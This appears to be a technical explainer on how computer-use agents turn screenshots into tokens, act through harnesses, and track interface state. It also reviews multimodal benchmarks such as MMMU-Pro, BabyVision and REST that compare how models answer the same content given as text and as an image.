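# Multimodal reasoning in computer-use agents: how well models combine text, images and interface state, and where they fail

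## How a model reads a screen and acts on it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A user types an instruction, say to move a meeting or clean up a spreadsheet, and the agent looks at the screen, clicks or types something, and looks again, until it reports that the job is finished. The agent's core is a vision-language model, which takes text and images as input and produces text, including commands for clicks and keystrokes. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies prompts, tools and memory, captures the screen and carries out the commands.

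Early agents worked mostly from text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 agents from research up to 2024. Text descriptions of the screen were the most common input overall, but screenshots had overtaken them by 2024. That change made multimodal reasoning more important, meaning the ability to draw one sound conclusion from text, images and the state of the interface. When an agent gets a task wrong, a failure of multimodal reasoning is one of several possible causes. Judging how likely it is requires knowing what information reaches the model and what is lost on the way.

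### From pixels to tokens

A language model turns each token, a short piece of text, into a vector, which is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Images must also be converted into vectors, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual method. Software cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and flattens each patch into a list of its colour values. A learned linear map turns that list into an initial vector. A vision encoder, a type of transformer neural network, then passes information between the patches, so that the vector for a patch containing half a letter also reflects the rest of the word. Finally, a projector converts the results into vectors of the size the language model takes.

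*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models whose projector, a small two-layer network, combines each 2 by 2 block of patch vectors into one token. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) lists 16-pixel patches for the 2-billion-parameter version, so each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels and represents its 3,072 colour values with 2,048 numbers. The model also encodes each token's horizontal and vertical position. It feeds vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, which keeps fine detail available alongside more abstract features.

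*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the previous generation, the patch vectors are placed in the language model's context just as word vectors are. The model attends to both while it writes its answer. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first layer in which image and text tokens can interact the fusion boundary. Before that boundary, most models use an encoder that was already trained on another objective. Kimi K3's encoder is instead trained from scratch together with the language model, and some models have no encoder and pass the patches through a single linear map.

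Fusion in that sense refers to the place in the network where tokens from different inputs meet. Fusion can also mean combining the information in several inputs into one belief or answer, and this behavioural sense matters more for agents. A model can bring the tokens together in the first layer and still combine their information incorrectly.

### A 1920 by 1080 screenshot in numbers

Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives the arithmetic for the company's Claude models. One token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of width $w$ and height $h$ costs

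$$\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$$

tokens. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels makes 69 columns and 39 rows, or 2,691 tokens. Claude models from version 4.7 onward take it at full size. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens, each such look at the screen costs about one cent.

Other Claude models accept at most 1,568 tokens per image and at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side, so the screenshot has to shrink. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the largest size that fits is 1456 by 819 pixels, which takes 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. At 1568 by 882, the screenshot would take 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens, which is over the limit. According to OpenAI's guide to image inputs, GPT-6 Astra instead uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The original screenshot then takes 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches, which a multiplier of 1.2 turns into 2,448 billed tokens.

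Shrinking a screenshot from 1920 to 1456 pixels wide scales it by about 0.76. A letter 12 pixels tall becomes 9 pixels tall, and a stroke one pixel wide becomes three quarters of a pixel, so the resizing blends it into the background. A 4K screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to the same 1456 by 819. A 12-pixel letter on that screen ends up under 5 pixels tall, though many operating systems draw text larger on such screens. The model cannot recover a distinction that the resizing has erased. It can also miss small details at full size, because an asterisk 6 pixels across fills less than a twentieth of a 28-pixel patch and the model has to detect it among 2,691 tokens.

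Harnesses have a partial remedy. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* includes a zoom command that captures one region at full resolution and returns it as a separate image. Zooming takes an extra step, and the model has to detect that a region needs a closer look.

A model that works by coordinates gives click positions in the pixels of the image it received, so if the screenshot was shrunk, the harness must scale those positions back up. For example, if the model outputs a click at (1092, 273), the harness must divide both numbers by the scale factor and click at (1440, 360) on the real screen. Without this step, the click lands 348 pixels too far left and 87 too high, on some other control, and the model appears to have chosen the wrong target. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* ranks resizing screenshots before sending them as the most valuable fix for developers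 whose clicks miss.

### The loop

An agent works in a cycle: observe, think, act, and observe again.

1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of the actions it can request. Anthropic's computer-use tool offers 17, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing text and pressing a key combination.
2. The harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model.
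3. The model writes some reasoning, in most current systems, and then a command such as a left click at a given point.
4. The harness translates the command into a real mouse or keyboard event and returns a result.
5. The harness captures the screen again and the cycle repeats. It stops when the model answers in plain text and requests no further action, or when the harness reaches its limit on steps.

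OpenAI's *Computer use* describes essentially the same cycle. In the notation that Sager and colleagues use, the model at step $t$ chooses an action

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i, h_t)$$

where $i$ is the instruction, $o_t$ the current observation and $h_t$ the history of earlier observations and actions. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing, and the tilde means that the choice is a draw from a probability distribution, so that the same screen need not produce the same click twice. The full record of a run, with every observation, piece of reasoning and action, is its trajectory.

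After a click, the result in step 4 may be only the word "OK", which confirms that the harness sent the click but not that the button responded. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. Current models can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if one returns an error. But a click on empty space returns no error, so the harness continues and the text goes wherever the keyboard focus is.

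### What the model gets, and how it names a target

Besides the instruction and the current screenshot, an agent may receive three other kinds of input.

An agent can read an interface through its structure, a text description that the browser or operating system supplies. On the web, this can be the document object model, the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code. It can also be the accessibility tree, which exists so that screen readers and other assistive software can describe an interface to people who cannot see it or cannot use a mouse. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) lists what an entry in this tree typically holds: a role such as button or text field, a name, a value, a position, the actions that the element supports, and whether it is enabled, focused, selected or expanded. Much of this is invisible in a screenshot, which can show the word "Send" without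 showing whether it belongs to a working button.

Applications often expose accessibility trees that are incomplete, out of date or wrong, and a drawing canvas or remote desktop may appear in the tree as one blank element. Sager and colleagues note that the tree on Windows is often of lower quality than web code. Web code is so long that harnesses prune it before passing it to the model. The model therefore receives incomplete text as well as an incomplete image, and the two can contradict each other.

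Earlier screenshots are another input, but a fifty-step task with a full-size screenshot at each step would use about 135,000 tokens on images alone. Harnesses have therefore kept only the last few images, a list of past actions, or a written summary. Anthropic's guide suggests keeping the last three screenshots by default, but advises against such pruning on its newest models, where removing an image also invalidates the reasoning that came after it. Under any of these schemes, a number shown at step 4 may be gone from the model's input by step 30 unless the model wrote it down.

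The remaining kind of input is tool output, such as the contents of a file, the response to a typed command, or a list of open browser tabs. It can include information that no window shows.

Anthropic advises putting the instruction before the screenshot because this makes clicks more accurate. A likely reason is that language models process their input in order, so the instruction can affect how the model processes the screenshot only if it comes first.

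To act on a control, the model has to identify it, either by giving screen coordinates, as in the click at (1092, 273) above, or by picking an element from a list. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* supports both. When the model sends a request to read a page, the harness returns lines of text describing its elements, such as a link named "Getting started" with the tag ref_2 and a button named "Search" with the tag ref_4. The model can then request a click on ref_4 without working out where the button is.

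Coordinates work for anything visible, including canvases and video, but they become wrong if the page moves, for example when a late-loading banner pushes it down by 40 pixels. An element reference still works after that shift, but it fails when the tree has no entry for the control. References also expire. In Playwright, a browser automation tool, they are valid only until the page changes. Some agents combine the two methods through set-of-mark prompting, which draws numbered boxes over the controls in the screenshot and lets the model answer with a number. All of these methods require grounding, which means turning a description of a control into the screen position or listed element to act on.

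### What a screenshot leaves out

The interface state is the actual condition of the software, and a good deal of it never appears on screen. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, a test of whether models understand changes on a desktop, write the state at time $t$ as

$$s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)$$

with these parts:

- $v_t$, the visible state: what the windows currently display.
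- $h_t$, the hidden state of applications: which control has focus, what is on the clipboard, which edits exist only in memory.
- $p_t$, the persistent state: files, saved documents, attachments.
- $r_t$, the runtime state: whether a program is running normally or has hung.
- $c_t$, the task context: corrections and safety constraints that apply to the job.

The task context is slightly odd company for the rest, since it belongs to the job and not to the machine. The other four parts together are the interface state. A screenshot is then a rendering,

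$$o_t = R(s_t)$$

and the trouble is that $R$ can map different states to almost the same picture.

A document with an hour of new edits may be saved, or the edits may exist only in memory. These two cases differ in both $h_t$ and $p_t$, and a crash would erase the hour of work only in the second. On screen, the difference may be a single character in the title bar, which a model with sharp enough perception could catch. But some programs don't show even that, so two states $s \neq s'$ produce exactly the same image, $R(s) = R(s')$, and better perception can't distinguish them. The agent has to remember that it pressed Ctrl+S and saw no error, read the file through a tool, or close and reopen the document to check whether the edits are there. The image can also change when nothing important has, as when a cursor blinks.

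Timing makes this harder because the model gets occasional screenshots instead of video. Pillai and colleagues point out that any number of unseen states may occur between consecutive observations. A notification may have taken the focus, or the application may still be loading. The new screenshot could therefore show the effect of the last action, the effect of something unrelated, or no effect yet.

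### One task and four ways to fail it

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Turn off notifications for my fullest mail account, but leave Work alone, and check that the change has gone through." The agent has opened the mail program's settings window, which has a row for each of three accounts, Home, Work and Archive. Each row has a coloured bar showing used storage and a switch for notifications, and there is an Apply button at the bottom of the window. Work has the longest bar, Archive has the next longest, and Home's is nearly empty. The accessibility tree lists three switches, all named "Notifications", and omits the bars because the program draws them as plain graphics.

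The agent's first step is perception, which means extracting what an image shows, such as a word, an icon or the position of a switch. Here, it must extract the lengths of three bars. If the model judges Home's bar longer than Archive's, it will turn off the wrong account's notifications, however well it does everything else.

Next, the model has to work out which account the user means. The bars alone point to Work, but the sentence rules out Work and leaves two candidates, so the model needs both to identify Archive. This is a cross-modal inference, a conclusion that requires information from two kinds of input. A model that ranks the bars correctly and can repeat the exception when asked, but still chooses Work, has failed at fusion.

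The model then has to act on the right switch, and it can make a grounding error at this step. Its reasoning may correctly name Archive's switch while the coordinate it gives falls in the row above. Or it may pick Home's entry from the three identically named ones in the tree.

If the click is right, the switch flips to off, but the program keeps the new setting in memory until someone presses Apply, so $v_t$ has changed and $p_t$ has not. An agent that reports success at this point has failed at state tracking, which means keeping a correct belief about the interface state from one step to the next, including the parts the screen does not show. So has an agent that presses Apply but misses the confirmation dialog that opens a second after its last screenshot. To check that the setting was saved, the agent would press Apply, deal with any dialog, close and reopen the settings window, and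 look at the switch again, so that the program has to display the stored value.

Archive's notifications are still on at the end in all of these cases, so a checker that inspects only the stored setting can't distinguish the failures. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to either ask narrower questions (which bar is longest, which account should change, where is Archive's switch, has the program saved the setting) or read the trajectory closely. If the written reasoning names Archive but the click falls on Home, grounding is the obvious diagnosis, provided that the reasoning reflects how the model chose.

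These four kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. If the harness blurs a label when resizing a screenshot, the resulting perception failure is caused by the harness. If the harness doesn't rescale a click, the error looks like bad grounding even though the model pointed correctly. One failure can also cause others. An agent that misreads the switch after clicking it carries a false belief about the state into every later step. Many other failures fit none of the four kinds, such as a poor plan, a forgotten part of the instruction, or a run that hits its step limit with the settings window still open.

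## Benchmark exams that need both a picture and a text

A benchmark exam is the simplest way to study a model's perception and fusion. The model receives an image and a question from a fixed set and writes an answer, which a program or another model compares with the answer key. The image doesn't change and the model has nothing to click, so the exam doesn't test grounding or state tracking. The score measures how often the model answers hard image questions correctly when someone has already picked the image and the question. It doesn't show whether the model would have looked at the right thing unprompted or, without a further check, whether it used the image at all.

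### Questions a model can answer blind

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding) is a set of 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it as *MMMU-Pro* after finding that models with no image input could answer some of the questions.

One of those questions comes with a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium, with five stages labeled A to E. Each of the four answer options pairs the letters with stage names, such as "attachment" and "lysis", in a different way. A student would need the picture to see what happens at each letter, for instance where the virus lands on the cell and where the cell bursts, and the text for the stage names and answer options. The student would then combine the two by matching each drawn event to its name and finding the option that gets all five right.

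Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, answered correctly without the picture or the joining step. It replied that it could not see the image but that the standard order of infection pointed to the first option. Illustrators tend to letter stages in order, and only the first option lists the letters in order. If the diagram's letters had been scrambled, the question would have required all three steps. Another MMMU question shows a cartoon and asks who supported the Grange, "represented by the standing figure". The question itself identifies the figure, so anyone who knows that the Grange was an organisation of American farmers can answer without the cartoon.

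A blind run measures how common such questions are: the evaluator gives the model the questions without the images and insists on an answer. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, cite an earlier result of 42.9% on MMMU without any visual input. Some of that is luck. If a model can work out a share $k$ of the answers from text or memory and guesses the rest with a success rate of $c$, its blind accuracy is

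$$B = k + (1-k)c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{B-c}{1-c}$$

With $B = 0.429$ and $c = 0.25$ for four options, $k$ is about 0.24, which suggests that nearly a quarter of the exam did not require the image. This estimate is rough because models often rule out one or two options and guess among the others, which the formula counts as partial knowledge.

### How MMMU-Pro closes the shortcuts

Yue and colleagues built their version in three steps. First, they had four text-only models answer every question ten times without the image. They counted a model as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and they removed the question if at least three of the four models could answer it. Questions that only one or two models could answer without the image stayed in. A model guessing independently each time among four options would get six or more right only about 2% of the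 time, so the bar is reasonably high. In practice, a model tends to repeat the same guess, so a few good questions were probably removed because of lucky guesses.

They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject. In the second step, human experts working with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 raised the number of options from four to ten. The experts also discarded 70 questions that were only weakly linked to their images, leaving 1,730.

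The extra options do more than reduce lucky guesses. GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options and 54.0% with ten. Random choice gets 24.9% and 12.8% on the two versions, and putting those rates into the formula above predicts a fall to about 59%. Fewer lucky guesses therefore explain a little over half of the 10.7-point drop. The rest presumably comes from new options close enough to the right answer for the model to choose them by mistake. This fits what Yue and colleagues saw when they read GPT-4o's answers, which was that models often chose the nearest option without working out a definite answer.

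In the third step, annotators displayed each question on a simulated screen, varied the background, font and text size, and took a screenshot or photograph. The model gets only that image, with no separate question text. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of a model's scores on the ten-option version and this vision-only version.

When MMMU-Pro was released in September 2024, GPT-4o had the highest scores, with 54.0% on the version with ten answer options and 49.7% on the version that puts the whole question in an image. Its average was about 52%, compared with 69.1% on the original MMMU. Yue and colleagues estimated that human experts would score 73.0% to 85.4%, based on experts' answers to the original questions rather than a new test. They assumed that reading a question from a photograph would not lower a person's score.

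Current models have passed that range. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* puts GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first at 90.64%, but it uses the easier four-option version, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Vals AI has since retired the exam as saturated, and its table stops before Claude Fable 5.2. The top twelve models in that table are within 2.6 points of each other, and Vals AI puts the standard deviation of a score at about one point, so the order near the top is unreliable. At the bottom, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.77%, which is worse than guessing, but the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91%, so a fault in the test run is a more likely explanation than an inability to process images.

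It is harder now than in 2024 to tell how much of the 89% depends on the images. The filter removed questions that four models of that time could answer without the images, but newer models know more. The questions have also been public for over two years, so they may have entered training data. Testing current models without the images would catch answers memorised from a question's wording, but neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI reports such a test. It would also miss cases where a model recognises a textbook figure and recalls the answer that goes with it.

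### When the question is inside the picture

The vision-only version is the part of MMMU-Pro most like a screenshot, where labels, warnings and graphics all arrive as pixels. Its questions and options match those of the standard version, so the drop in scores between the two gives an initial indication of the modality gap, the difference in accuracy when the same content comes as text and as an image. The drop was 4.3 points for GPT-4o and 14.0 points for the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B.

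Bad reading is the obvious suspect, and Yue and colleagues tested it by having each model transcribe the question from the image. They scored the transcript by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn it into the original:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B read text in images about equally well, scoring 87.8% and 88.1%. Their exam scores were also fairly close when the question was supplied as text, at 38.0% and 41.9%. When the question was in the picture, LLaVA fell to 24.0% and InternVL2 only to 38.0%. Telling models to transcribe the question before answering barely helped. GPT-4o scored 49.7% with that instruction and 49.4% without it.

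Yue and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty integrating what they read with what they see. In one example, a question included a picture from the First World War, and the model chose the League of Nations. The wider context of the question pointed to the Second World War and the United Nations, so the model had given a cue in the image more weight than the text. They also classified 60 of GPT-4o's errors on the vision-only version and attributed 46% to reasoning, compared with 26% in the corresponding analysis of the original MMMU.

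This evidence suggests that models have a problem combining text and images, but it is weaker than it looks. A transcript can be 90% accurate and still get the one digit wrong that decides the answer. The photograph also contains the question, ten options and the figure, so the figure gets fewer pixels than when the model receives it separately. Some of the lost points could therefore come from errors in perception. A person who labels an error as "reasoning" relies on the model's written explanation, which may not show an early misreading.

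### Counting, tracing and comparing

An agent needs little college knowledge to pick the longest of three bars or follow a line between two boxes in a flowchart. Chen and colleagues built BabyVision to test such skills with as little language as possible. It has 388 questions, each with its own image, across 22 types. About a third are multiple choice, and the rest need a short written answer. The questions average 26 words, and annotators rejected images that required reading or cultural knowledge.

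Sixteen adults took the whole exam and averaged 94.1%. When the exam was released in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. On a sample of 20 questions, it trailed six-year-olds by about 20 points, though the children all came from one school population.

Four models from 2025 have scores from both Vals AI and Chen and colleagues:

| Model | MMMU-Pro, four options | BabyVision |
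|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 14.2% |
| Grok 4 | 76.3% | 16.2% |

The scores in the two columns are not directly comparable, because guessing yields many more correct answers on a four-option exam. The gaps between models are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were less than 5 points apart on MMMU-Pro's college questions and 35 points apart on BabyVision's elementary vision tasks. A model can evidently score high on MMMU-Pro and still be very poor at the kind of visual perception that BabyVision measures.

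Results also varied a great deal by type of question:

- **Counting.** Gemini 3 Pro counted matching patterns correctly 61.4% of the time, against 92.7% for adults. On stacks of blocks, where some blocks are hidden behind others, it managed 20.5%, the best of any model. Adults got every one right.
- **Tracing lines.** On one tracing task Gemini 3 Pro reached 83.3%, while most of the other models scored close to zero. On another, which requires connecting endpoints through a tangle, GPT-5.2 did best with 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro fell to 13.2%. Adults got 89.5%.
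- **Comparing shapes.** The best score for finding two identical figures among similar ones was 26.5%, from Doubao-1.8. Adults got 80%, so people find this one hard as well.

In one tracing question, winding lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The text only says which objects to follow. Gemini 3 Pro described its route confidently and in detail, but it switched lines at a crossing and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core. It interpreted the question correctly, and its answer matched the route it described. The error was in perception, so being better at combining the text and image would not have fixed it.

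Chen and colleagues suspect that models lose the necessary detail by turning shapes into words. For example, a curve becomes "goes left, then down", which fits two lines at the next crossing. The models' written reasoning does look like this, but the vision encoder might already have lost the detail, in which case the clumsy description would be a result of the loss. In a second test, Chen and colleagues gave three image generators 280 adapted questions to answer by drawing on the picture, which avoids words in the answer. The best generator scored 18.3%, and all three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. The comparison is loose because the systems and scoring were different, but it doesn't support the idea that words are the only bottleneck.

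Reasoning at length helps less on BabyVision than on college questions. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored 19.5% on BabyVision without its reasoning mode and 22.2% with it. On the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step raised its score from 42.7% to 55.0%. Reasoning can help a model work out a formula or a historical date, but it doesn't give the model any more detail about a picture it has already misread.

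Roberts and colleagues introduced ZeroBench in 2025. Its 100 difficult questions each require several visual steps, and 334 easier subquestions test steps along the way. The subquestions can help show whether a model miscounted or made an arithmetic error, which can't be determined from a wrong final answer alone. All 20 models in the original study scored 0% on the main questions, so those scores couldn't be used to rank them, but they left room to measure later progress.

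The release tables for Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra include neither ZeroBench nor BabyVision, so the scores above are historical and are weak evidence of how well those models count or trace. A more recent hint comes from *Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, a test by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software. The test covered 67 everyday visual tasks, including object counting and defect detection. Claude Fable 5 got 50 right and came tenth. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the rank is unreliable. Still, failing a quarter of ordinary visual tasks is a lot for a model that scored 89.31% on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro.

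### The harder sets of 2026, and what tools change

Developers have largely stopped reporting MMMU-Pro in their own announcements. It is missing from the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the multimodal chapter of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers Chartography, BenchCAD, OSWorld 2.0 and GDP.pdf instead. Some of these replacements are close to exams, while others require the model to produce a document or operate a computer. Artificial Analysis also runs VIALS-AA, which asks about evidence in scientific images, and HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, 272 of which include an image. In its Multimodal Knowledge Agent test, an agent has to produce finished professional work from architectural drawings, schematics and clinical scans.

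The new benchmarks still distinguish the leading models. Google DeepMind reports 72.5% on Chartography for Gemini 4 Carbon and 46.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 leads Vals AI's MMMU-Pro table. BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, may stop distinguishing them sooner, because OpenAI reports 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores on such tests depend on whether the model may use tools. Cropping helps with small detail, as the zoom command does. Code can also measure what the model would otherwise judge by eye. For example, a short program can count separate patches of one colour or compare two bars pixel by pixel, so a model that writes it correctly only needs to recognise that the patches or bars matter. Tools probably help most with small print, counting and exact comparison, and least with questions like the one about the Grange, where the model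 lacks the necessary knowledge.

A score with tools therefore measures a different ability from a score without them. OpenAI labels its results "no tools" for one test of finding controls on a screen and "w/ tools" for Humanity's Last Exam, the larger set from which HLE-Diamond derives. The score without tools is the relevant one for judging what a model can see, but someone choosing a model for an agent needs the score with the tools that the agent's harness provides.

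### From exam to screen

An agent's chance of completing a task can't be predicted simply by multiplying exam accuracy across its steps. At 89% per step, a model would get through fifty steps without an error about 0.3% of the time. Agents do far better than that, partly because most screens are much easier to read than a college diagram, and partly because an agent can look again and correct itself.

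Rankings don't carry over reliably either. Google DeepMind's table includes two image tests and a version of OSWorld, a set of whole tasks on a desktop:

| Model | Chartography | Blueprint-Bench 2 | OSWorld-2.1, offline subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 72.5% | 58.6% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 54.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 49.7% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% | 51.2% | 87.2% |
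| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% | 41.9% | 76.8% |

Across the five models, the rank correlation between Chartography and OSWorld is 0, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Claude Opus 5.5 is fourth on Chartography and first on OSWorld, while Gemini 4 Argon is second on Chartography and last on OSWorld. Five models from three companies are far too few to establish that image skill is irrelevant to computer use. All five may interpret images well enough for most OSWorld tasks, in which case planning, persistence and training on interfaces would decide their order on OSWorld.

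Exams are more useful for predicting particular failures. A model that can't compare lengths or follow a line through a crossing will probably fail whenever a program shows the information only as graphics. The same weakness may not matter in an application whose structure lists the values as text. Scores by question type are therefore more informative than the total, and a low score is more informative than a high one.

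A high score on these exams doesn't measure an important part of an agent's job, which is noticing what matters on a screen without being asked about it. An exam question about a mail program's settings window could ask which account, other than Work, is closest to full. An agent sees the same window without the question and has to work out for itself that the storage bars matter.

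## Controlled tests of the same content given as text and as image

MMMU-Pro's vision-only version measures the modality gap only roughly, because it also shrinks the figures. Paired tests avoid this problem by using text-only questions. An evaluator gives a model the same question once as text and once as an image of that text, then compares the answers. Both versions contain the same information, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the form of the input. Many papers also use "modality gap" for the separation between text and image vectors inside a model, but "representation gap" is a better name for that.

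### REST: one question in three versions

A good example is REST, short for Render-Equivalence Stress Tests, the work of van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*. Its questions come from four sets:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions at school level.
- GSM-Symbolic, school arithmetic problems in words, with open answers.
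- SOEBench, 150 new puzzles in which letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. The model gets clues such as 2A + B = 15 and has to work out the value of an expression such as 3B − A + 2C.

The image version shows the whole question in black type on white, at 200 dots per inch. The mixed version splits this content between image and text. In multiple-choice sets, the question is an image and the options are text. In the other two sets, the background or clues are an image and the final question is text. Neither part contains enough information to answer the question, so the mixed version requires a simple cross-modal inference.

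The model also has to transcribe each image, and the main scores count only questions for which the transcript has every letter and digit right. This is much stricter than MMMU-Pro's transcription score. To keep the text easy to read, van Sprang and colleagues left out questions that were longer than 800 characters or contained mathematical typesetting code. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in all three versions.

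They measured consistency in two ways. The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of the $N$ questions that get the same answer in every version:

$$\text{RER} = \frac{|\{q : f(q_{\text{text}}) = f(q_{\text{image}}) = f(q_{\text{mixed}})\}|}{N}$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer. The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) considers only questions that the model can answer correctly in at least one version, and gives the share of these that it gets wrong in some other version. If $c(q)$ is the number of versions answered correctly,

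$$\text{CFR} = \frac{|\{q : 1 \le c(q) \le 2\}|}{|\{q : c(q) \ge 1\}|}$$

Suppose a model transcribes ten questions perfectly and then answers them like this:

| Questions | Text | Image | Mixed | Same answer? | $c(q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right | right | yes | 3 |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | no | 2 |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | no | 1 |
| 9 | wrong (B) | wrong (B) | wrong (B) | yes | 0 |
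| 10 | wrong (A) | wrong (C) | wrong (D) | no | 0 |

The model's answer is the same in all three versions for seven of the ten questions, so RER is 70%. The model answers eight questions correctly in at least one version and gets two of those wrong in another, so CFR is 2/8, or 25%. Question 9 raises RER because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Question 10 lowers RER because the model's wrong answers differ, but it does not affect CFR because none of them is right. RER and CFR do not show which version is easier, so one also has to compare accuracies, which here are 80% for text, 70% for mixed and 60% for image.

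### What REST found

Across 15 models, RER on correctly transcribed questions ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Including the misread questions lowered no model's RER by more than 1.6 points. Models therefore give different answers to the same question in text and image form even when they read the image correctly.

The bottom of that range partly reflects inability to solve the puzzles. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny solved under 1% of the SOEBench puzzles from text, and a model that is guessing will seldom guess the same number three times. At the top, GPT-5-mini was inconsistent on 9.3% of questions and failed in at least one version on 8.7% of those it could solve. Some of this may be chance, since GPT-5-mini has no setting that makes its output repeatable, and two runs on the same text would probably also differ sometimes.

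Text was usually the easier version, as these accuracies show:

| Model | MMLU, text | MMLU, image | SOEBench, text | SOEBench, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 87.8% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1% | 85.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4% | 77.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 81.6% | 78.4% | 42.7% | 49.3% |

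MMLU has been online as text for years, so models may have memorized some of its questions in that form. SOEBench helps check for this because its puzzles were new. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that text still has an advantage on SOEBench, but it looks much weaker there. Text beat image for 12 of 15 models on MMLU and for only 9 of 15 on SOEBench, where many of the differences are small for a set of 150 puzzles. Memorization probably accounts for part of the advantage on the older sets.

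Over all four sets, the models found the mixed version, which split each question between text and image, easier than the image version, which put all of it in the image. Joining the two halves was therefore not the main difficulty in this very simple kind of cross-modal inference.

Asking models to transcribe the image before solving the problem, which could help if they reason better over text, had mixed results. GPT-5-mini gained about a point on every set. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on SOEBench but lost 3.5 on MMLU, and DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 13.1 on MMLU. The models transcribed and solved in a single answer, with the image still in their input and part of their output limit used for the transcript, so this is a weaker remedy than giving them a clean transcript in a new prompt.

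REST+ varies the appearance of the image by rendering each of 1,085 MMLU questions in ten ways: nine combinations of three fonts and three resolutions, and one in colour. InternVL3-14B had the highest RER, 72.1%, while GPT-5-mini fell to 67.6%. Some of that fall is due to the larger number of versions, since ten images and a text give a model more chances to disagree with itself than three versions do. Resolution mattered a lot for some models. When it dropped from 200 to 50 dots per inch, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of perfect transcripts fell from 94.3% to 57.4%, and its RER over all questions fell from 76.3% to 53.6%. InternVL3-14B barely changed. Most models also did better with coloured type than with black, and red and yellow helped most often. Nobody has a good explanation for this, and yellow type is hard for people to read on white.

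The models tested in REST were mostly small ones from 2025, and the newer closed models ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Two larger open models, with 72 and 78 billion parameters, were only marginally more consistent than smaller models from the same families. Even so, the REST scores are poor evidence about a current flagship model that reasons at length before it answers.

### Do models reason less about images?

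One explanation for the gap is that models do less work on a problem when it is given as an image. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, and some scored much lower from images than from text. On GSM8K, another set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% from text and 30.7% from images. When the model transcribed the image and then received its own transcript as a new text prompt, it scored 94.8%, which shows that it could both read and solve the problems.

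Across the tests, Qwen3-VL-8B's responses averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, hardly more than the answer itself. Sun and colleagues also classified 4,195 errors, using GPT-5.2 with human review. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on text and 16.7% on images, as one would expect of a model that skips the working. Reasoning and factual recall errors kept about the same share, from which Sun and colleagues infer that images leave knowledge and logic intact. That inference goes too far, because there were more errors on images overall, so the same share means more errors of these types.

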